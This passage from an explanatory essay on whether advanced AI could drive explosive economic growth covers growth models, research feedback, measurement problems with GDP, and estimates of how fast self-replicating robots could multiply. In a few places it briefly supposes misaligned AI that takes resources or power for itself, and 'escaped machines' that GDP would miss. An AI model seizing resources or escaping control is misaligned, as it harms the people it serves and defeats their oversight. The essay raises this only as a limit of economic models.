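(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.50 − 0.02) = 4.3%.

Once they are cheap enough, labor's 25% joins the computers' 2%:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = 45%.

The doubling time of world output falls from 16 years to 18 months. (The 45% compounds continuously, so over a full year output would rise by 57%.)

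The calculation assumes that computer prices keep falling at the same pace. If prices stopped falling after the transition, growth would be 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, no faster than before. If they halved every five years, it would be about 21%. In *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, by contrast, output can grow explosively without technological progress, because two machines always make twice as much as one.

Hanson also tried two variations. In the first, people insist that other people do some jobs, and labor keeps a weight of 5%. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In the second, technology improves as producers gain experience. Lowering labor's weight from 25% to 24%, and raising that of computers by the same amount, then ends steady growth, and the growth rate rises without limit. Such a sensitive model is poor evidence about what a real economy would do, and Hanson based the paper's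 conclusions on the version without this learning effect.

In Hanson's model, the number of machine intelligences grows faster than output, so consumption per intelligence falls quickly. Consumption per human could still rise rapidly, as long as humans kept a constant fraction of the capital.

### When machines do the research

Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their AI models to develop the next ones, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Whether this kind of feedback makes growth accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

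In the standard model that Trammell and Korinek use, technology improves at a rate proportional to

L^λ ÷ A^β,

where L is now the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. A positive β means that each further improvement takes more effort. The ratio λ ÷ β, or *q* for short, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises if research effort rises by 1%. For the US economy as a whole, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that *q* is about a third.

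Now let machines do the research. Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1% directly, and then by more as the extra output pays for extra capital, until it is up by 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) percent, where *c* is again capital's share. An economy that spends a constant part of its output on machine researchers has that much more research effort too, which raises technology by a further *q* ÷ (1 − *c*) percent. If this is more than the original 1%, every round of improvement is larger than the last and growth accelerates. The condition is therefore

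*c* + *q* > 1.

| What machines do | *c* | *q* | Sum | Does growth accelerate without a growing population? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | No |
| Research only, with a higher estimate of *q* | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.93 | No |
| Research and production, with land receiving 5% | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1.28 | Yes |

The higher estimate in the second row adjusts for the decline in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. AI developers could avoid this decline by copying their best system. If capital can't replace labor in production at all, the condition is stricter, and *q* alone has to exceed 1.

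In some fields it may do so. Semiconductor efficiency has improved about five times as fast as the number of researchers working on it has grown, which suggests a *q* of around 5. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Both estimates may be too high because they count progress that partly came from outside each field. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that feedback through software alone would sustain accelerating AI progress, about 65% for chip design alone, and about 80% for chip production alone. These estimates are for progress in AI, and economic output could lag well behind it.

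*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the fields in a network, so that better software can speed up research on chips and better chips can speed up research elsewhere. The model also includes economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, the model reaches a singularity within six years, with machines doing all the software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors.

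In that paper, "explosive" means that the growth rate keeps rising, whatever its level, whereas Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu require growth of about 30% a year. An economy whose growth rose from 2.0% to 2.1% and then to 2.2% would be explosive only by the 2026 paper's definition. The six-year result is more dramatic than this example, but it comes from one calibration of one model and depends on *q* in software staying as high as it has been.

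Even a low *q* allows a temporary burst. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Such a burst might also lead to machines that can do everyone else's work, in which case the more favorable condition in the last row of the table would apply.

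Several things could keep research from speeding up. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so beyond some point extra researchers may add almost nothing. AI systems may also need information that only a working economy generates, such as what people learn on the job, and this would grow only as fast as output. Companies invest in an invention because they expect to profit from it until a better one replaces it, so few would pay for the next one if better ones arrived every week. For these reasons, Trammell and Korinek are more confident that automating production would speed up growth than that automating research alone would.

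### The historical argument

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that a feedback of this kind has operated before. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. World growth passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Growth in the leading economies then stopped accelerating and settled at about 2% per person. AI workers would restore the feedback, because people can build more of them whenever output rises.

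One piece of evidence comes from five regions that were isolated from one another until about 1500. Their levels of technology in 1500 rank in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck. Davidson notes that geography could explain some of this, since Eurasia began with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did.

Davidson also reports evidence against a smooth feedback. David Roodman, then a colleague, built a model on this mechanism. It fits the long-run data fairly well but underpredicts growth around the industrial revolution. Most papers on very long-run growth explain that period as a one-time structural change. Data from before 1500 are too uncertain to show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps. If it rose in steps, history gives less reason to expect another acceleration soon, though it would not rule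 one out.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examine whether anything would prevent explosive growth once AI could do most or all jobs. Their 130% threshold refers to what statistical agencies would measure under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies. They support the case for explosive growth with a rough calculation. If running an AI worker takes as much computation as a central estimate for the human brain, the hardware and electricity cost about $15,000. In their model, explosive growth then requires people to save about 20% of output, an ordinary rate. If the brain uses ten times as much computation, people would have to save all output, so the calculation no longer supports explosive growth at the hardware prices of the time. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

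They then judge how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation limits the development or use of AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or another input runs short | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | Unlikely |
| People can't get AI systems to do what they intend | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
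| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Fundamental physical limits bind | Very unlikely |

Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude only that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all work. Several unlikely obstacles can together produce such odds. If nine independent obstacles each had a 7% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance of getting past all of them would be 52%. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections are not independent, since several become serious only if intelligence turns out to be less useful than they expect.

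### Bottlenecks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones give the best-known version of the bottleneck objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The formula *g_A* ÷ (1 − *c*) implies that if automation simply raised capital's share, growth should have been rising ever since the industrial revolution. But US growth and capital's share were both fairly stable for most of the 20th century. Aghion and colleagues suggest that growth may depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve, however good people become at everything else.

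Trammell and Korinek work through how continuing automation could produce steady growth. When machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, the same workers move to the remaining half, and each of those tasks gets twice as much labor. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output grows at a steady exponential rate. Two centuries of automation are therefore compatible with growth of 2% a year, and faster growth requires machines to take over all the remaining tasks or to take them over much more quickly.

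Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a bottleneck can leave a lot of room. Suppose machines do unlimited amounts of every automated task, while people do the remaining fraction *f*. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ *f*)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If people keep 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold, enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30%. If they keep 25% and σ is a third, it rises eightfold, enough for about eight years. Spread over 20 years, the eightfold rise would give only 11% a year. So the answer depends on how quickly machines take over the other tasks, and the formula contains nothing about time. It also assumes unlimited machine labor, which at first would be far from true.

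### Misalignment as a cost

Misalignment, the failure of AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, enters Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations only through the same formula. If companies can't trust a system, they may not use it, or they may have people check its work and make the important decisions. Either way, people keep more of the tasks, so *f* is larger. Erdil and Besiroglu say that 25% is not as implausible as it might seem if alignment is very difficult. They also suggest that visible failures could lead governments to regulate AI more strictly.

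This is a reasonable way to model an unreliable employee, but not a system that takes resources or power for itself. Such a system would not leave its tasks to people, so no value of *f* describes what it does. "Unlikely" in the table describes the chance that misalignment keeps growth below 30%. Misalignment could be common or disastrous without changing that entry, for instance if the disaster came after several years of very fast growth.

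### Falling research productivity and limited demand

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, criticizes Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper. It accepts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but not that growth of 30% could last. One of its objections is that long-run growth in the simplest models depends on a knife-edge condition. If doubling the machines slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually peters out, and if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates without limit.

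Research feedback removes part of this problem, because *c* only has to exceed 1 − *q*, which is 0.68 with Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 for *q*. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that *q* won't stay at 0.32. American research productivity has been halving every 13 years, according to the 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues that also produced the estimate of *q*, and the foundation expects the return on research to fall toward zero unless there is a major breakthrough.

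The estimate of *q* already accounts for the halving, so the halving alone does not refute the models. If output and research effort both grew by 30% a year, a *q* of 0.32 would give technological progress of about 9% a year. If land received 5% of income, progress of about 1.3% a year would be enough to sustain that growth. *q* would therefore have to fall from 0.32 to below 0.05 before research feedback became too weak to sustain it. However, nobody has measured *q* in an economy remotely like this one, and Davidson warns against trusting any growth model too much.

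The essay's other main argument is that demand would limit growth. Someone who owns a hundred cars still has only 24 hours a day to drive them, and if owners spent all their income on new machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This is a fair challenge to an economy in which 91% of output is new machines, because those machines are worth building only if someone will eventually want what they make. If people's wants are easier to satisfy than the models assume, additional machines are worth less and *A* falls, since it measures value rather than quantity. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people with ordinary incomes would happily live as the richest people in their countries do, and that this alone would multiply output many times over in most countries.

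### Self-replication with owners

In all of these models, machines multiply because people decide to reinvest, and the machines use land that its owners make available. None of the equations represents machines taking land that people are using to grow food.

Erdil and Besiroglu come closest to looking beyond this. When discussing people's preference for human-made goods, they say they care more about the ability to change the physical world than about gross world product. They add that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if output did not, but they don't model any of these.

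The results are also conditional. Growth accelerates if machines become good enough substitutes for people and if resources and demand allow it. Trammell and Korinek decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, including those in their closing remarks on existential risk. Davidson estimates a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives this century, and of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. These estimates, like Erdil and Besiroglu's, are for gross world product alone.

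## Whether real GDP would register rapid change

The models of automation measure growth in real output, so their results depend on how economists add up thousands of different goods. Escaped machines are not counted in the total because nobody wants them. Changes that people would welcome can also have surprisingly little effect on the total, and a few can lower it.

### How statisticians add up growth

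Real growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by how much people spend on each:

*g* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good and *w*₁ is its share of total spending. If people spend 20% of their money on a good and its quantity rises by 1%, real output rises by 0.2%.

A large price change complicates this because the shares before and after can differ greatly. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) imagines an economy that makes only apples and brass. A new technique cuts the price of brass by 90%, and people buy five times as much of it.

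| | Apple price | Apples bought | Brass price | Brass bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 3 | $1 | 3 |
| Year 1 | $1 | 3 | $0.10 | 15 |

At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or 36%. Since 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has used the geometric average of the two growth factors and linked each period's growth to the next in a chain (Whelan 2000, *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*). For apples and brass, the average is √(3 × 1.36), so measured output roughly doubles. Brass now takes a third of spending instead of half, so further growth in brass production will add less to measured growth.

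### When the average measures wellbeing

Trammell (2026) shows in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that this average tracks wellbeing if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that rich and poor divide their budgets the same way. We can then rank any basket of goods by an index, *U*, that doubles when the quantity of every good doubles. People buy goods until prices are in proportion to what one more unit of each is worth to them, so 1% more of a good raises *U* by 1% times that good's share of spending. Adding these effects across all goods shows that real consumption grows at the same rate as *U*. Since *U* depends only on what people consume now, the order in which goods became plentiful doesn't matter.

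In reality, people do not share the same homothetic preferences. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Measured growth can therefore depend on the order of events.

Suppose people spend 80% of their money on food and 20% on concerts. When food becomes more plentiful, the share spent on concerts rises to 30%, but the shares don't change when concerts become more plentiful. Now suppose both goods become 10% more plentiful, one after the other. If food comes first, it adds 8% to real consumption and concerts then add 3%, for a total of about 11%. If concerts come first, they add 2% and food then adds 8%, for a total of about 10%. People end up with the same amounts of food and concerts in both cases.

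The gap can be larger when an economy changes a lot. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) describes three imaginary countries that start and finish in identical conditions, but chained statistics would put their growth rates between 2% and 3.5%.

### A welcome invention that lowers growth

In Trammell's simplest example, an economy at first produces only food, the quantity of which grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once performances are established, their number grows by 1% a year. There is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy either good in a day, so as food becomes abundant, another meal is worth less and less compared with another performance. Quartets take a growing share of spending. When they take half, real growth is 3%, and as their share approaches 100%, growth falls toward 1%.

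People in this economy have as much food as they would have had if nobody had invented the quartet, and they also have music. Yet their real GDP eventually falls far below what it would have been without the invention. If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall further. People would then consume only food, in the same quantity as if quartets had never existed, but their real GDP would be lower.

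The example works because the new good grows more slowly than the old one. Many new goods, such as semiconductors, don't. But Trammell gives two reasons why an economy that invents more goods might have slower measured growth. One is that researchers have to divide their time among more products. If a fixed number of researchers can improve productivity by 5% a year when they work on one good, they might manage only 1% a year on each of five. The other is that producers often get better at making something by making a lot of it, and they make only small quantities of a new good while it is expensive.

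New goods could hold measured growth down even if machines could do every job and output of all the old goods grew explosively. This differs from the bottlenecks that Aghion and colleagues describe, where growth depends on tasks that are hard to improve. New goods could also raise measured growth if their output grew faster than the average.

### Goods that become free one after another

Trammell's more extreme example has an endless range of goods, numbered continuously, so there is a good 2.5 as well as a good 2. Each good becomes free in the year that matches its number, and until then its price is proportional to the time remaining. No single good can give people more than one unit of utility, however much of it they consume. Their budgets stay the same from year to year.

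Everyone consumes unlimited amounts of the goods that are already free, and spends money only on goods that will become free within a year. Goods that will become free later than that are still too expensive. The following figures, calculated from Trammell's formulas, track a single good through the last year before it becomes free.

| Time until the good is free | Quantity each person buys | Growth rate of that quantity, per year | Spending on the good, relative to the average |
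|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 years | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 |
| 0.1 years | 2.3 | 434% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 years | 4.6 | 2,171% | 0.18 |

Apart from rounding, the last two columns multiply to 400% in every row. Real growth therefore stays at 400% a year, although the quantity of every good eventually becomes infinite. People stop spending money on each good just as its growth takes off. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since families became smaller.

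The example is a weaker objection to GDP than it first seems. Utility in this economy rises by one unit every year, so a steady growth rate is a reasonable summary of how people's lives improve. The 400% growth rate also depends on how quickly goods become free. If the whole process ran a hundred times more slowly, growth would be 4% a year, and if it then sped up tenfold, growth would rise to 40%. In this model, GDP growth would therefore rise if goods became free faster, even though it can stay constant while the quantity of each good explodes.

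### Limited demand and shorter working hours

Another economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report expected a similar drag from goods that already exist. Suppose productivity rises by 50% a year for one product and by 10% for another, and people want some of both. The first product becomes cheap, spending moves to the second, and overall growth falls toward 10%. When manufacturers became very good at making refrigerators, people spent the savings on things like vacations, surgery and classes instead of buying ten refrigerators each. The reviewer added that customers may want some things to stay inefficient, such as a good restaurant meal or a hand-spun suit.

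The same reviewer argued that explosive growth in productivity, meaning output per unit of labor and capital, need not produce explosive growth in output. If productivity rose by 30% a year and wages by 10%, someone who started work at 21 would earn about four times as much by 35. Many people would retire early or work far fewer hours. If people cut the labor and capital they supplied by 23%, a 30% rise in productivity would leave output unchanged (1.3 × 0.77 ≈ 1). Even if AI could replace people in every task, the reviewer put the probability of explosive growth at about zero for output and perhaps 20% for productivity.

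Davidson replied that if robots did the work, people could rest without reducing output. As for demand, he pointed out that average world income was about a sixth of average US income. Raising everyone to the US level would multiply world output by about six, which is nearly seven years of growth at 30%. The reviewer called this a good counterargument and allowed that limits on demand might be a century away, although growth of 30% would bring them much closer. The reviewer also agreed that people may never feel they have enough health, so they might want enormous numbers of robots for medical research. Given these concessions, a probability of about zero looks too low, because even a few years of catching up could meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

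The reviewer's other possible solution to the demand problem was new products, which people could buy with their extra income. Trammell's quartets show that this works only if the new products grow fast enough.

### Smooth curves and old prices

US real GDP has grown roughly sixfold since 1960. This seemed far too low to Wentworth, because his desk held a laptop, a smartphone and several other things that would each have cost at least a hundred years' average income in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all. He argues that real GDP gives almost no weight to a good after its price collapses. Over long periods, real GDP therefore mostly follows the goods that technology has changed least, such as housing.

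Wentworth concludes from this that GDP's smooth growth through earlier technological revolutions is almost no evidence about whether progress in AI will be gradual, though some people argue that it means progress probably will be. In Wentworth's view, real GDP would look smooth even after a sudden jump in AI, because statisticians would value output at the prices that prevailed after the jump, and goods that AI hadn't made cheaper would dominate the total.

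This relies on valuing past output at recent prices. Wentworth acknowledges that US statistics are chained instead, but expects similar results over long periods. Chaining matters more when output jumps suddenly. In the apples-and-brass economy, chained output doubles in the year of the breakthrough rather than growing smoothly. A jump can go unnoticed in chained figures only if the goods it affects take a small share of spending both before and after it. That could easily happen with a military system, or with software that is nearly free from the start, but it is less likely if AI takes over most ordinary work.

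Giving cheap goods a low weight can also be correct. In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, one commenter gave the example of wine made in 2058. Nobody can buy it today, so its price is effectively infinite. In 2058 the price will fall to something ordinary, but nobody will think the world has been transformed. Wentworth agreed that GDP measures neither value nor utility, but still thought that 1960 prices were about right for judging how strange the present would look to someone from 1960.

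Whelan calculated what happens to US growth in 1998 when output is valued at older prices.

| Prices used | US real growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, US real GDP grew by more than 30% in 1998, which passes the threshold for explosive growth. Older prices give more weight to goods that have since become cheaper, above all computers. Whelan objects that people bought so many computers only because the price had fallen, so it makes little sense to value them at an old price that would have prevented the sales.

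Trammell objects with a thought experiment in which the oceans turn into orange juice. The oceans hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometers, so at $2 a liter the juice would be worth more than 20 million times the world's yearly output. Trammell argues that people near the coast would get free juice, but that the economy wouldn't have exploded in any meaningful way. The change would also kill most sea life, so a measure based on old prices could show the largest boom in history during an ecological disaster.

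### Gaps that better data could fill

Many familiar complaints about GDP concern what it leaves out and have nothing to do with path dependence. GDP includes the work of cooking a meal in a restaurant but not the work of cooking the same meal at home. People also get a great deal of software for free, and improvements in the weather or health have no market price.

If everyone had the same homothetic preferences, better data could in principle solve all these problems. Researchers could ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free app, and count the app at that value. They could price home cooking, leisure and better health in similar ways.

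Such gaps can be large. Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that used language models to extract product details from 5.1 million listings in Sears catalogs and adjust prices for changes in quality. On the new index, Americans' real consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, or about 4.2% a year, compared with 10.3-fold, or about 2.6% a year, on standard indexes. But even if statisticians knew the exact quantity and quality of every meal and performance in Trammell's first example, they would still find growth falling from 5% toward 1%.

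### Energy use and the value of a life

Trammell doubts that any single measure could replace GDP for every purpose. He suggests tracking energy consumption to see how quickly people are using up the universe's resources. Energy use rises with the physical scale of activity, whether or not anyone wants the results, so in principle it would include the activity of escaped machines as well as owned ones, but it would largely miss the benefit of a cheap cure for cancer.

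To assess wellbeing, *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) combines interest rates with the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much pay people give up for safer work. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,370 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation used in 2024.

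The value of a statistical life rises for two reasons. People may have more to lose by dying, because they expect better lives, or an extra dollar may matter less to them. To separate the two, Trammell and Jones use interest rates. If people save willingly at a rate of 5% and discount the future by 1% a year, they must expect the worth of an extra dollar to fall by about 4% a year. This leads to the formula

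growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate.

This calculation of lifetime utility uses no price index, so it avoids the problem of how to weight different goods. From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by an average of 6.0% a year, and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. Assuming a discount rate of 1%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, to about seven times its 1940 level. With an alternative series for the value of life, it rose to about five times that level. In calculations based on real consumption, lifetime utility usually only doubles.

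The estimates depend heavily on each input, however. If the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term US government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Trammell and Jones's baseline estimates also vary strangely by period, with growth of 10.1% a year in the 1940s but a decline of 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* considers other explanations for the large rise up to 1980. For example, people may have become more afraid of death because fewer believed in heaven, or they may have changed their minds about how dangerous certain jobs were. The method is a promising way around the weighting problem, but its estimates are too uncertain to show whether wellbeing is growing at 2% or 4% a year.

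### Where GDP does track prosperity

Trammell accepts that in most ordinary comparisons, higher real GDP goes with a better life, whether between countries in the same year or within one country over a few years or a century. As evidence, Trammell cites *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010), which builds a broader measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality. But Jones and Klenow also found that welfare grew faster than income from 1980 to 2000, by an average of 2.54% a year compared with 1.80%, largely because people were living longer.

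But correlations of this kind don't show which of two possible futures would be better. Trammell imagines a list of potential goods, with food output growing by 5% a year, quartets at half that rate, haircuts at a third of it, and so on. If people invent the first *n* goods, long-run growth is 5 ÷ *n* percent a year. Each extra invention makes everyone better off but slows growth. Even so, countries with higher GDP in any given year can afford more of everything, and people are better off in later centuries than in earlier ones.

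So far, the error from assuming homothetic preferences appears modest. Jaravel and Lashkari (2023), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, corrected US figures for the fact that richer households buy different things. At 2019 prices, the correction lowers growth in real consumption per household from 1955 to 2019 from 2.07% a year to 1.89%. At 1955 prices, corrected growth would be higher than the standard figure, so even the direction of the error depends on the base year. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, find a larger effect if spending has moved toward slow-growing services because people became richer or their tastes changed, rather than because relative prices changed. In that case, the resulting drag on growth is twice as important for welfare as standard measures imply.

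These results come from periods of ordinary growth. Real consumption in Jaravel and Lashkari's uncorrected data rose less than fourfold in 64 years, while growth of 30% a year would raise output about 700-fold in 25 years. Nobody knows how people that rich would divide their spending between more of the old goods and small amounts of new ones. Trammell still sees a powerful argument that output would explode if robots could build more robots, but he thinks changes in what people buy could make measured growth much faster or slower than it suggests.

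He also tentatively grants that real GDP growth might be a decent guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. Path dependence would not be a problem for this use, because how wild a change feels can also depend on the path between the same start and end points. Spending is a much worse guide to attention for dangers, since people could think about an escaped machine all day without spending anything on it.

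## Physical estimates of how fast machines and organisms can replicate

An engineer can count machines, kilograms or watts without asking what anyone would pay for them. This avoids the problem of how to weight different goods. If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, the time it needs to grow from one size to another is

*T* = doubling time × log₂(final size ÷ initial size).

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor, so thousandfold growth takes about ten doublings and millionfold growth about twenty. An error in the final size therefore affects the total time much less than an error in the doubling time. A final size ten times larger than expected adds only 3.3 doublings, whereas a tenfold longer doubling time makes the whole process take ten times as long.

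### Von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Some people thought this was logically impossible, because the machine would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever.

Von Neumann imagined a machine with an arm and a tape of instructions, surrounded by spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. The tape doesn't need to include a description of itself, because the machine can copy it directly.

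Von Neumann used a mathematical model to prove that a pattern could reproduce itself. The model is an endless checkerboard on which each square has 29 possible states and changes according to the states of its neighbors.

The proof leaves out the supply of parts. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) point out in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, that replication is trivial if the parts supplied are already complicated. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into another finished robot would "reproduce" very easily. A factory on the Moon, by contrast, would have to start from soil. Engineers say that a system has closure if it can make all its own parts, generate its own power and control its own work.

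### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA study grew out of a 1979 workshop. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), participants compared two ways to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. An ordinary factory would take 6,000 years, while one that first built more factories would take less than 20.

The next year's study sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory that could turn lunar soil into another 100 tons of machinery each year. In the simplest version, every factory builds its own copy, so the number of factories doubles annually. In a faster version, all the factories work on the next copy together. Two factories finish a copy in six months and three in four months, so each new factory starts contributing earlier, and the total grows about 2.7-fold a year.

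| Working years | Factories if each builds its own copy | Factories if all work together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 18 | 131,072 | 36.9 million |

The study's best-known figure, output of about a million tons a year after ten years, comes from the right-hand column. The simple version gives 51,200 tons. The study also assumed that the factories would work only half the time, so ten working years would take twenty calendar years. This is presumably because solar-powered machines would stop during the two-week lunar night.

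Both columns assume complete closure. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90–96% closure was achievable, with the rest, such as microchips and ball bearings, coming from Earth. If a growing system needed 4% of its mass from Earth, 512 factories would need about 2,000 tons of supplies a year, and the shipments would have to double every year along with the factories. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knew how small a fully self-sufficient set of machines could be. The world's industry has closure, but it includes a huge number of different machines and the people who run them.

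The table also assumes that factories never wear out, which Freitas and Merkle consider unrealistic. If every machine made one copy and then broke down, the number of machines would never grow. Freitas and Merkle also note that people might switch some replicators from making copies to other work.

Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, said in 1979 that the technology for such a factory already existed and that development might take about a decade. His successors did not fund the work, and nobody has built one. On Earth, robots were already starting to make other robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese plant, planned by Fujitsu FANUC, where industrial robots would build other robots under about 100 supervisors. FANUC expected the plant's yearly output to rise from $70 million to $300 million in five years, doubling every 2.4 years. But the plant could get whatever it didn't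 make from the much larger economy around it.

### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how quickly robots could multiply once AI can do all the thinking and robots can do all the physical work. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which might raise physical output about tenfold, mostly by bringing ordinary workers and companies closer to the best ones. Growth after that would depend on robots building robots.

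The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast fully automated production would be with today's physical technology.

The first estimate starts from US manufacturing, which adds about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of buildings and equipment. If all of this output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this time by a factor of two to four. The calculation excludes the cost of human labor, but Davidson and Hadshar assume that the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh it. They conclude that doubling would take a year or less.

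The second method is based on a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the job of a worker who earns $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. But this assumes that the robots' makers can rent existing factories. At a large scale they would have to build new ones, and building them in weeks instead of a year or two would be extremely expensive. Accounting for construction raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human thinking bring it back down to about one year.

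The final estimate is about a year in the note's main text and "a few years" in its appendix. Both methods are less physical than they look. They compare the market value of what machines make with the cost of the machines, so they depend on today's prices, which would change a great deal if robots became that useful. The first method is essentially a calculation of *A* in the growth models, which measures how much capital a unit of capital can produce.

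Robot production currently grows more slowly, doubling about every three years on average across different kinds of robots, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. High-precision reducers, a type of gear, currently limit humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times the present level. Production would reach that limit after about five doublings, which would take 15 years at the current pace, or five if output doubled every year. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit as demand grows.

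### How much acceleration matters

Davidson and Hadshar expect each doubling of the number of robots to take less time than the last, because costs in many industries fall as producers gain experience. From the rates at which costs have fallen, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

To estimate where growth would stop, they assume that a humanoid robot uses about 100 watts, as a human body does, and that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth is available to power the robots. This would support 100 trillion robots. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so the number could double about 30 times.

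| How often the growth rate doubles | Time for 30 doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|
| Never | 30 years |
| After every 5 doublings | 10 years |
| After every 3 doublings | 6 years |
| After every doubling | 2 years |

Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate the doubling time itself. By the time robots reached the limit, it would fall to a few days on their conservative assumptions, a few hours on their middle ones, and less than a second on their aggressive ones. No factory could build a robot in less than a second, so experience curves clearly can't continue that far. They suggest days or weeks as a more believable minimum doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

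A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong objected that this should be a lower bound, because evolution has no reason to find the fastest possible design. The objection is sound, but the exact limit makes little difference to the total time. In the third row of the table, the first few doublings take most of the six years. A minimum doubling time of one week would add less than two months. The estimate depends far more on how long the first doubling takes and how soon it can begin.

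### Octopuses and sunlight

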